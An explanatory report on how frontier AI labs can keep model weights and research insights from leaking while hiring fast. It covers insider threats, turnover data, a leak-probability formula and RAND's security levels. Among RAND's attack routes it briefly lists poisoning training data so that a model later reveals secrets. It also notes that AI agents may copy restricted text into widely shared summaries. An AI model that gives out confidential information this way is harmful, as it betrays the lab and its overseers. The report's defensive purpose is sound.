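# Preventing leaks of frontier AI research when a lab is hiring fast

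## What a frontier lab keeps secret and how it gets out

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Like any technology company, it wants to keep its product plans, supplier terms and financial figures from competitors. It also has two assets that most companies lack. One is its trained models, each stored as a file of numbers called model weights. The other is the know-how for making better models, which security researchers call algorithmic insights. A lab can guard its weights well and its insights poorly, because stealing a file is very different from stealing know-how.

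A leak is any unauthorised disclosure of a lab's confidential information, whether careless or deliberate. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to that information, such as an employee, a contractor or a member of a partner company's staff. An engineer who reads a design document for work and describes it to a friend at another company has leaked it, because permission to read the document does not include permission to share its contents.

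### Weights and insights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The lab sets those numbers by training the model, which means feeding it enormous quantities of text and repeatedly making slight adjustments to the numbers to improve its output. The US research organisation RAND (2024) uses the word "weights" for everything a model learns during training. When training ends, the lab saves the weights in a file, and anyone who has that file and a program to run it has the model.

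A frontier model's weights are a large file. RAND estimated that they take up terabytes of storage and expected that to grow. At about three kilobytes per page of plain text, one terabyte holds some 300 million pages. Nobody can memorise that much, and sending it over a network produces traffic that a security team can monitor or cap. The lab can also keep few copies, because most people who work with a model only need to query it, which they can do through an interface that doesn't give them access to the file. Weights can still leak. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

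An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts insights by the stage at which they apply. Some apply to the main training run, such as a rule for how much data to use with a model of a given size. Others improve a model after that run, often at low cost. The rest make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable, for instance by having a small model draft text that a large one checks.

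Insights vary widely in size. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which a thief would have to copy much like any other software. A tuning trick can fit in a few sentences, and small insights are no less valuable than large ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, which Google researchers published openly in 2017. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that if the researchers had kept it secret, the idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

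A lab also cannot keep an insight in one place. The same training recipe may exist in code on a laptop, a shared document, a company chat thread and the memories of five people. Locking the code repository does not protect the other three. Many people also need the recipe to do their jobs, since a technique cannot go into a product if only its inventors know about it. RAND made the same point in 2024 about a model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, noting that it is far smaller than the weights, that more staff need to know it, and that an engineer can memorize it and take it out of the building.

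Some insights become apparent when a lab releases a product. Once a company sells a model that visibly works through a problem before answering, competitors know that this is possible and can start looking for the method. A subtle change to the training process, however, may leave no outward sign. Most insights also lose their value in time, because something better replaces them or another lab finds the same thing independently, which can take weeks or years. The two assets, weights and insights, overlap somewhat, since anyone who holds the weights can learn something from them about how the lab made the model.

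### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights has a working model almost at once. According to RAND, they also need enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which they may be able to work out from the file. RAND estimated in 2024 that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training costs far more: RAND cited $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In August 2025, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) described training runs approaching $1 billion. A thief avoids that cost and can adapt the model to new purposes with no further research.

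The stolen file is, however, a copy of one system on one date, and its value falls as the lab and its rivals train better ones. A stolen insight is not a working model, but the thief can apply it to every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. An adversary who had obtained the method before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but could have made any language model of their own much more useful, and the advantage would have carried over from each generation to the next.

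Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result, and access to the leader's methods would in principle remove that disadvantage. But the rate averages over many improvements, and most of the famous ones appeared in public papers. It doesn't measure the value of any one secret, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to estimate.

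The value of a leaked insight depends on what its new owner can do with it. Using a training recipe takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. A group without them might sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use part of it to fix one specific weakness. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came close to leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this partly to better algorithms. But DeepSeek still needed a large stock of machines. The $5.6 million it reported covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

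In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said that thieves can use AI secrets faster than chip secrets, because AI secrets are code and a chip thief still has to build the hardware. That seems right for a trick that runs on machines the thief already owns, but it is much less true of a method that helps only in a very large training run.

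So it is hard to say in general whether losing weights or losing insights is worse. A criminal group with modest equipment would gain more from the weights, while a state or large company that already trains its own models might well prefer the insights. Delaney and Acharya add that as models take over more AI research, a stolen model could itself produce new insights, so a thief who took the weights would gain some insights too.

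### Why it concerns more than the company

If a competitor gets hold of a lab's methods, the obvious loser is the lab. Other people have a stake for two reasons.

A leak can put capabilities in the hands of people who do not apply the same safeguards. A lab that offers a model as an online service can refuse some requests, monitor use and close accounts. Someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines avoids these controls. Leaked research insights can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Techniques for improving a finished model are often cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a small team, or even one person, could use them to get more out of models that anyone can download. Whether this is dangerous depends on the technique, since help with weapons poses a greater risk than better medical reasoning.

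The other reason is that a leak can shorten the time available for testing. New models spend months inside a company before release, and staff use that period to test them. Delaney and Acharya suggest that society could use it too, for example by letting cybersecurity firms use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. This works only while nobody else has an equivalent. A lab that believes it is six months ahead can spend two months on testing and still expect to be first, but if a leak eliminates its lead, the same two months may put it behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is "highly contested" how large these harms are, and even whether the wider spread of AI know-how does more harm than good.

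### Five kinds of leak

RAND's 2026 report lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain a lab's insights, including armed break-in, and matches them to five levels of attacker and five levels of protection. A simpler grouping of leaks, by who discloses what and why, is more useful for someone managing a growing staff.

Careless talk or publication can leak secrets without any bad intent. In July 2025, according to Delaney and Acharya, a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Leaks through conversation are harder to trace. AI researchers come from a culture of open discussion, and they may not know which details their employer regards as secret. The twenty specialists RAND consulted in 2025 consistently put human sources at the top of their concerns, and the risks that stood out included employees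 letting things slip at conferences and social events. This is expert judgement rather than a count of cases, which would be hard to make because casual remarks leave few records.

The best-documented leak is a case of theft for gain or for the benefit of a new employer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material on the company's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, according to the evidence in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he was founding his own AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Accusations between employers are more common than convictions and much harder to assess. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus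 secret files to Apple* reports OpenAI's allegation that a worker moved files on unreleased hardware to a personal account before returning to Apple. Apple says it has found no evidence of this, and it had already sued OpenAI over similar conduct in the opposite direction.

A state can recruit someone who already works at a lab or get its own agent hired there. Recruiters offer money, appeal to a cause or make threats, sometimes after luring the target into a small breach they can later use for blackmail. Planting an agent takes longer because the state has to train a strong applicant and wait for the lab to hire them. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a milder scenario that OpenAI has given its staff to think about, in which a spy at a playground with a child befriends an employee and keeps asking about work.

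There is less public proof that a state has done this inside a frontier lab than the warnings suggest. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved Ding knew that China's government stood to benefit. His seven theft convictions stood, and as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports, he was sentenced to one day less than a year. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In a separate case, prosecutors have charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record conversations through a device behind a conference room television. He is charged under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and his lawyer calls the alleged conduct completely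 out of character. A lab that finds such a device has to respond before it knows what kind of leak it has. States also have strong reasons to hide their involvement, so the lack of a proven case offers little reassurance.

Disclosure to the press differs from other deliberate disclosures in its audience and often in its motive. Mint's description of OpenAI's security training draws on "people familiar with the matter", and is itself a minor example if OpenAI did not clear them to talk. Nobody could build a better model from what they said. Other disclosures to journalists may include technical secrets or reveal a danger that the public has good reason to know about.

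Finally, an outsider can use an employee's account. The attacker tricks someone into giving up a password, or finds one that a developer has left exposed, and can then open whatever the account's owner can. RAND's specialists judged both routes feasible even for amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who prepares training data. If every employee can open every code repository, whoever takes over her account can read all of them. Limiting each team to its own repositories reduces this to her team's material and whatever colleagues have shared with her. Chat messages alone can reveal secrets. Delaney and Acharya write that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company's researchers design their models.

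## How hiring and turnover change the risk of a leak

Almost every leak involves an insider or an insider's account. Hiring adds insiders, and departures reduce the risk less than one might expect, because researchers who resign still remember the training recipe after they return their laptops. Both effects apply to frontier labs, which are growing quickly and losing senior staff to each other.

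### How fast the labs are growing

Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information. At the end of 2024 it had fewer than 1,000, according to *Mỹ*, an account of CNN reporting in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which takes the figure from the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. So at least 4,300 of those 5,300 people, or four in five, had been there for 21 months or less.

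Estimates from the months in between don't agree well. Palazzolo gave around 3,000 for May 2026, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, which draws on public professional data, puts the 2026 figure at 4,747, up from 1,929 in 2025. An outsider can easily be wrong by a thousand people about a company growing this fast. Only some of the staff work near the research. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which summarises Anthropic's study of its workforce, reports that the technical share of staff fell from 61 to 56 per cent in a year as sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If that share still held in September, about 3,000 people were in technical jobs.

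In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026*. Most of the new hires would be in product development, engineering, research and sales. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

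Headcount is less informative for the other large labs, because Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI are all part of much bigger companies. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, had about 22,000 employees, many of whom build rockets, when it sold shares to the public in June 2026.

Two firms have tried to measure how well the labs keep people. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, tracks careers through a database of about 650 million professionals. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) describes SignalFire's retention rate as the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still there at the end of their second year. Zeki, whose results Fortune (2026) published, counts how many researchers and advanced engineers join a lab for each one who leaves. The yearly loss in the table is calculated from SignalFire's rates,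 assuming that people leave at a steady pace.

| Lab | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Yearly loss this implies | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |

Neither column measures leak risk directly. SignalFire published its rates in May 2025, so they describe people who joined by the spring of 2023, when Anthropic had a few hundred employees at most. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also notes that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess. Zeki's ratio depends on both hiring and departures, so DeepMind's fall from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 could mean that more people are leaving,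 that the lab is hiring fewer, or both. If a lab doubles its hiring and the same number of people leave, its ratio doubles even though retention hasn't improved. Someone estimating the risk of a leak needs separate counts of arrivals and departures, and a lab's own personnel department has both.

Where people go matters as much as how many leave. Of those who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Zeki's report, three in five went to a direct competitor: 25 per cent to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. A year earlier, engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one, according to SignalFire findings reported by Fortune (2025).

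In mid-2026 some of the best-known people in the field changed employers. Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, to Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that by 23 June the departures had led some to ask whether DeepMind could stay at the front of the field. Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* adds Andrej Karpathy and Barret Zoph to the list. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, and within days was reported to be returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help build their successors. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, she was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up within a year, and several of the researchers Meta had recruited at great expense quickly left, some of them for OpenAI.

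Frontier labs hire from one another. In 2026, Anthropic hired co-founders of both OpenAI and xAI, according to *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026). OpenAI hired a prominent researcher from Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026). These moves are not evidence that anyone disclosed anything, and the law in most places protects people's right to take their general skills to a new employer. But each of these hires also remembers particular experiments, including failed ones, and cannot easily forget which approaches are not worth trying.

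### What growth and turnover do to the risk

The simplest effect of hiring is that more people can see the secret. If a lab lets all technical staff read its research documents, every technical hire adds a reader. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on an employee's behalf, now add readers too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents were working about six hours for each hour their human colleagues worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An agent with its user's access may copy a line from a restricted document into a summary for a wider audience, and quite possibly nobody will read the summary closely enough to notice.

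Fast hiring also leaves less time to check each person. Anthropic offers some indirect evidence of this. Its hires per recruiter rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level between December 2025 and May 2026. If recruiters worked the same hours, each new employee got almost 30 per cent less of their time. But AI tools may have made up the difference by taking over scheduling and email, and recruiters don't usually run background checks themselves, so the figure is better evidence of pressure on the hiring process than of a failure in it. Younger companies also start with weaker defences against spying. In 2024 Axios reported that Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years, while John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advised smaller firms, said some of them "just haven't thought about it at all".

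New employees don't yet know what is secret. A lab may forbid them to discuss unreleased research, but they still have to work out whether that covers a remark about batch sizes or about which supplier's data was poor. People mostly learn this from colleagues, who may well be new themselves if half the staff arrived within the past year.

These newcomers are mostly experienced. The share of juniors among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent, according to Financial Express. An experienced hire is probably more discreet than a junior one, but learned what to keep secret at a company with different rules. Someone from a lab that published its data-filtering methods could describe the new employer's methods to a friend without realising they were confidential.

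Experienced hires also have more friends at rival labs. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, found that Anthropic and OpenAI both recruit most heavily from Google and Meta. People who spent years on the same team keep in touch after one of them leaves, and they still like talking about work. Each may reveal a little in return for what the other has just said, so confidential information can leak gradually.

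Money can weaken or strengthen employees' loyalty. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new recruits come for the money and not the mission. Someone who joined for the money may leave for a higher offer, and may be more willing to sell information. But employees with large shareholdings have a lot to lose, so few bribes would look attractive to them. At the price Anthropic set for its flotation in November 2026, about 5,100 of its employees held shares worth more than $1 million and some 2,800 held more than $10 million, according to Tiền Phong.

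But the wealth is unevenly spread. Andrew Benson, who runs a company that tracks private shareholdings, said that a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 has probably done considerably better than a senior one who joined early in 2026. The newest staff therefore have the least to lose. Longer-serving staff also have less to lose as they sell their shares, and Anthropic let employees sell up to a tenth of theirs on the first day of trading.

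Finally, former employees still remember useful secrets after their accounts are closed. The number of people who do grows as more leave, but not without limit, because most insights lose their value in time. Suppose that 450 people leave a lab each year and that a typical secret stays valuable for two years. Then about 900 former employees know something a competitor would still want. If secrets stay valuable for only six months, the number falls to 225. Moving quickly therefore gives a lab some protection, as long as it keeps producing new insights.

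### A worked example

Suppose a lab grows from 2,000 to 4,000 employees in a year and loses 450 people along the way. It must hire 2,450. The table compares it with two labs that stay the same size, each losing and replacing 15 per cent of its staff over the year. The growing lab's turnover is also roughly 15 per cent, since it averages about 3,000 employees. The starting sizes, growth and departures are all assumptions, and every lab is assumed to give all its staff the same access.

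| | Growing lab | Steady lab of 2,000 | Steady lab of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start (assumed) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Departures (assumed) | 450 | 300 | 600 |
| Hires | 2,450 | 300 | 600 |
| Staff at the end | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| People with access at some point in the year | 4,450 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| Share of year-end staff with under a year's service | 50 to 61% | at most 15% | at most 15% |

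The range in the bottom row depends on who leaves. If all 450 people who leave are original staff, 1,550 original staff remain alongside 2,450 newcomers, who make up 61 per cent of the total. If all 450 are newcomers, each group makes up half.

The growing lab has let nearly twice as many people see its secrets as the steady lab of 2,000, but slightly fewer than the steady lab of 4,000. Judged only by how many people have seen the secrets, rapid growth is no worse than already being large. The growing lab differs in how many of its people are new, which matters only if new people are riskier than those who have been there longer.

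### The chance of at least one leak

A simple formula turns these headcounts into probabilities. Let *n* be the number of people who know a secret, *t* the number of years it has to last, and *r* the chance that any one of them leaks it in a year. The chance that a given person keeps it for a year is 1 − *r*, so the chance that all *n* keep it for *t* years is 1 − *r* multiplied by itself *nt* times. For small *r* this is very close to exp(−*nrt*), where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. The chance that the secret gets out at least once is what remains:

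P = 1 − exp(−*nrt*)

This example uses *r* = 0.001, or one leak per thousand people per year. That value is illustrative, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. The 3,000 is the growing lab's average headcount. The smaller groups are access lists, the named people who may see a given piece of information. In one row, half the people on the list are newcomers, who are assumed to leak three times as often as anyone else.

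| Who knows the secret, for one year | *r* = 0.0001 | *r* = 0.001 | *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.6% | 5.8% | 45% |
| 120 people | 1.2% | 11.3% | 70% |
| 120 people, half of them newcomers | 2.4% | 21.3% | 91% |
| 3,000 people | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |

When the list is short and leaks are rare, the probability of a leak is nearly proportional to the length of the list. Doubling the list from 60 people to 120 nearly doubles the probability, and filling half of the longer list with newcomers nearly doubles it again. This doesn't hold for a list of 3,000. Cutting that list to 1,500 halves the expected number of leaks, from three a year to one and a half, but lowers the probability of at least one leak only from 95 to 78 per cent, so the lab may feel it has achieved little.

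Dividing up a lab's secrets mostly reduces the damage from each leak. Suppose the lab puts its 3,000 people on 50 separate lists of 60, each for a different secret. By the formula, the chance that some secret leaks during the year is still 95 per cent if *r* stays the same, because all 3,000 people still know a secret. Each leak would expose only one of the 50 secrets, but a board that judges the policy by whether leaks have stopped would think it had failed.

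These estimates assume that people leak independently, but leaks can share a cause. A rival may hire a whole team in one week. An unpopular management decision can anger dozens of people at once, and a stolen password can expose material that hundreds of people can read, however discreet they are. Suppose a lab has equal numbers of good years, in which nobody leaks, and bad years, in which *r* is 0.002. The average *r* is still 0.001, but the leaks are now concentrated in the bad years. For the list of 120 people, the chance of a leak in a year barely changes, falling from 11.3 to 10.7 per cent. For 3,000 people, it falls from 95 to 50 per cent.

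So the formula is more reliable for a short list than for a whole company, and its 95 per cent figure should not be reported to a board as a forecast. Some events, such as a competitor opening an office nearby or a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, are also worth watching for because they can raise the risk for everyone at once.

### Where a leak rate could come from

There is no good public measurement of *r* for an AI lab. The best-known attempt to estimate something similar is David Robert Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), which looks at how long large conspiracies could stay hidden. It uses three secrets that came out: PRISM, a US National Security Agency surveillance programme (up to 30,000 people who might have known, over about six years); the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated (about 6,700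 people over 25 years); and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence (about 500 people over six years).

Grimes estimated a leak rate per person by assuming that each secret had a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM and Tuskegee both gave about four leaks per million people per year, and the FBI case gave about 245. He used the lowest rate for his main results, to favour the conspirators. For 3,000 people over one year, the lowest rate gives a 1.2 per cent chance of a leak and the highest gives 52 per cent. The rate of 0.001 in the worked example is about four times his highest rate.

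Critics found several problems with the paper. All three secrets it studied had come out, so they can't show how many others were kept, and the true leak rate could be lower. The rate could also be higher, because Grimes may have counted staff who didn't know the secret. If only 300 of the agency's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the rate among those who knew was about a hundred times what he calculated. Grimes also made a mathematical error in modelling conspiracies whose members die off: the chance that the secret had already come out could fall over time, which is impossible. He later corrected the error, which makes no difference over a single year with a fixed group.

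The bigger difficulty for a lab is that Grimes studied a different kind of secret. His conspirators risked punishment if the truth came out, and he counted only exposure to the public. An AI researcher has friends who would enjoy hearing about a clever technique, and other employers would pay well for someone who knows it. A competitor that learns the technique has good reason to keep quiet. This suggests that the leak rate at labs is higher than Grimes's lowest figure, perhaps much higher, but his data can't be used to estimate by how much. His paper is more useful for its method, which a lab could apply to its own log of known incidents.

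### New staff or leaving staff?

The threefold rate for newcomers in the example is also an assumption, and the evidence for it is weak. Much of the relevant research comes from CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected hundreds of cases of insider crime. *Insider Threat Control: Using Centralized Logging to Detect Data Exfiltration Near Insider Termination* (Michael Hanley and Joji Montelibano, 2011) reports that many insiders who stole their employer's intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving.

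If a typical employee stays for three years and half of all thefts happen in the last month of employment (both figures are assumptions), an employee is 35 times as likely to steal in that month as in any other. Even so, the great majority of people who resign take nothing, so a lab that treats every departing employee as a suspect will nearly always be wrong.

The pattern may be somewhat weaker than the known cases suggest. Companies often examine the laptop of someone who has left for a competitor but seldom examine anyone else's, so they find more of the thefts that happen near a departure. Many firms also keep insider cases quiet to protect their reputations, so researchers' databases omit them. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, doesn't fit the pattern well, because he joined in 2019, began uploading files in 2022 and did not resign until the end of 2023.

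The closest CERT evidence on length of service is a 2012 study of 80 fraud cases in the US financial sector. Adam Cummings and colleagues found that insiders had worked for their employer for more than five years on average before they began committing fraud. Stealing money from a bank differs from stealing a training method from a lab, and most employees at today's labs have been there for less than five years. Still, the finding does not support the idea that new hires pose the greatest risk.

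Departing employees therefore account for far more of the deliberate file theft in these data than new hires do. New hires probably make more mistakes about what they may say, but CERT's cases are mostly crimes, and nobody has published a comparable count of careless disclosures at conferences by length of service. A lab that wants to justify extra restrictions on new staff should cite their unfamiliarity with the rules, not suspicion of their motives.

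When labs recruit from each other, the same person is a new hire at one company and a leaver at another. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios, and Apple accuses OpenAI in court of drawing confidential information out of applicants. CERT's evidence suggests that a lab hiring hundreds of people from its competitors meets them in the weeks when they are most likely to have taken something from their old employer.

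## Deciding what to protect and against whom

A lab with thousands of employees can't restrict all its information to a few people, because most of its staff couldn't do their jobs. It has to choose which information to guard most closely and how capable an attacker to defend against. The most detailed public guide to both choices is the report on algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published at RAND in July 2026. It adapts a scale that RAND designed in 2024 for model weights.

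### How RAND built its scale

The RAND team consulted its twenty specialists in May 2025, ten of them at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten in writing, and held longer interviews with eight experts. It also searched the literature for documented thefts and workable techniques. Of the 44 routes of attack in the resulting catalogue, 38 come from the 2024 report. The other six matter more for insights, mostly because an insight can fit in a conversation or on a screen. They are:

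- drawing information out of someone through seemingly innocent conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation
- learning from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding a recording device inside it
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away

As an example of watching from outside a building, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 1980 case in which US drug agents used a telescope to read labels on containers in a flat across the street.

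The specialists answered yes or no to whether each kind of attacker could use each route. RAND converted their answers to a five-point scale, compared attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences, and adjusted the defences where the two didn't match. A high score therefore means that most of the specialists thought an attack was possible. The scores don't measure how common attacks are, and RAND had no count of incidents to check them against. Only one participant listed AI research as a field of expertise, while four listed security engineering and three listed human intelligence (recruiting and manipulating people), so the group knew more about how spies get into a company than about which training methods are worth stealing.

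### Five attackers and five levels of protection

RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity, meaning the people, time and money behind a single operation. For each capacity, it describes an insight security level, a set of protections that should stop most attacks at that capacity. Each level includes the protections from the levels below it and RAND's protections for model weights at the same level.

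| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Main additions to protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Basics such as two-step login, encrypted disks and intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | The same basics across the whole company, and a habit of sharing research only with teams that need it |
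| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | Sensitivity labels, formal access lists, a ban on personal devices for research, and monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each body of secrets, two-person access, isolated networks, and limits on travel and remote work |
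| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Shielded buildings, government-style clearances, no remote work, and possibly living quarters on site |

RAND puts insiders at level 3 with criminal syndicates because it judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. Most insiders have far less money and technical skill than a syndicate, but they already have access. A lab that mainly worries about its own growing staff therefore needs level 3. Researchers begin to notice the restrictions at this level, though defence contractors already work under similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab operates, and the secure buildings and vetting they require take years to set up, so a lab that might need them has to start planning before it is sure.

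The scale is less helpful against a rival that hires a lab's former employees. The specialists thought that even amateurs could exploit such people. A rival can just ask a new colleague how their old lab cleaned its data. Moving from level 3 to level 4 would help only by reducing what that colleague could learn before leaving.

RAND doesn't rank the measures within a level, and it accepts that a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Its specialists disagreed about the higher levels. Some with a cybersecurity background doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding were worth the money, while those with an intelligence background mostly considered them essential against states. Both groups agreed that strict security is expensive and that weaker security leaves gaps, but they disagreed about whether the secrets justified the expense, which depends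 on what the secrets are.

### Classifying three secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest looking at six properties of an insight. How hard it is to protect depends on size (how much a thief has to carry away), access (how many people need it for their work), medium (where it is kept) and observability (whether outsiders can infer it from the product). How much a thief would want it depends on transferability (how many models it works on) and shelf life (how long it stays useful). The table applies these properties to three invented examples.

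| | Training trick | Training codebase | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One sentence | 50,000 lines | Ten pages and 500 test questions |
| Access | 20 people who set up training runs | 400 engineers | 30 testers and some outside reviewers |
| Medium | A settings file, a chat thread and memories | A code repository and laptops | A document and a data file |
| Observability | None | Very little | High if the lab publishes its results |
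| Transferability | Works on almost any language model | Partly tied to the lab's own machines | Works on other labs' models |
| Shelf life | Perhaps a year | Years, though parts go out of date | Years, unless models train on the questions |
| Decision | Tell as few people as possible | Allow wide reading but block bulk copying | Publish the method, keep the questions private |

If the training trick saves a tenth of the computing power in a $1 billion run, it is worth $100 million each time the lab uses it. The only strong protection is a short access list, because nothing can stop a person from remembering a trick that fits in one sentence. But the settings file that contains it may be in the codebase, where 400 engineers can read it. At the illustrative rate of one leak per thousand people per year, the chance of a leak within a year would then rise from 2 per cent to 33 per cent, assuming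 all 400 notice the trick. The lab can avoid this by keeping the setting in a separate file that only the 20 people on the access list can open. Because one secret often exists in several places, RAND doesn't prescribe a set of protections for each type of insight.

The codebase is easier to protect because, like a file of weights, it is too large to memorise. A lab can let hundreds of people read the code where it is stored, provided it limits how much they can download.

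The safety test is the hardest to classify. High transferability normally counts in favour of secrecy, since a method that works everywhere is more useful to a rival. But a rival that adopts a good safety test may release safer models, which benefits everyone. The six properties help a lab estimate how hard a secret is to keep and how much others want it, but not whether anyone would be worse off if it became public. RAND takes no position on which insights should be secret, but says the decision should also take into account whether an insight could enable harmful capabilities and how likely others are to discover it independently. In this example, the lab can safely publish the method but not the questions, because a model trained on them could pass without being safe.

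A lab should classify its failed experiments too, which are easy to overlook because no product contains them.

### How much to lock down

In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays on the future of AI, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that labs need to protect their insights against states years before they need to protect their weights to the same standard. He wrote that stealing the weights of GPT-4 would help China little, but that labs were already developing the methods that much more powerful systems would depend on. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept those methods secret, an advantage he equated to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He forecast that without better security, they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

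He thought such secrets could be kept, because probably only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. He gave the example of trading firms, which keep their advantage even though their staff could give it away in an hour's conversation. The comparison has some force, but traders don't expect to publish their methods, whereas many AI researchers do.

Aschenbrenner's forecast period ended in mid-2026 with no public proof that a state had stolen a training method from a frontier lab. That is weak evidence against his forecast, since a successful theft would probably stay hidden. Security has improved somewhat. In 2024 Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. By August 2025, according to Delaney and Acharya, Google was describing Gemini 2.5 as aligned with RAND's level 2. But RAND designed level 2 to stop a single professional with $10,000,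 not an intelligence service.

The Chinese company DeepSeek quickly matched the kind of breakthrough that Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without publishing the full training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek could have done this through independent research, a leak, or distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The short interval is as consistent with Aschenbrenner's fear of leaks as with the view that rivals would have caught up anyway.

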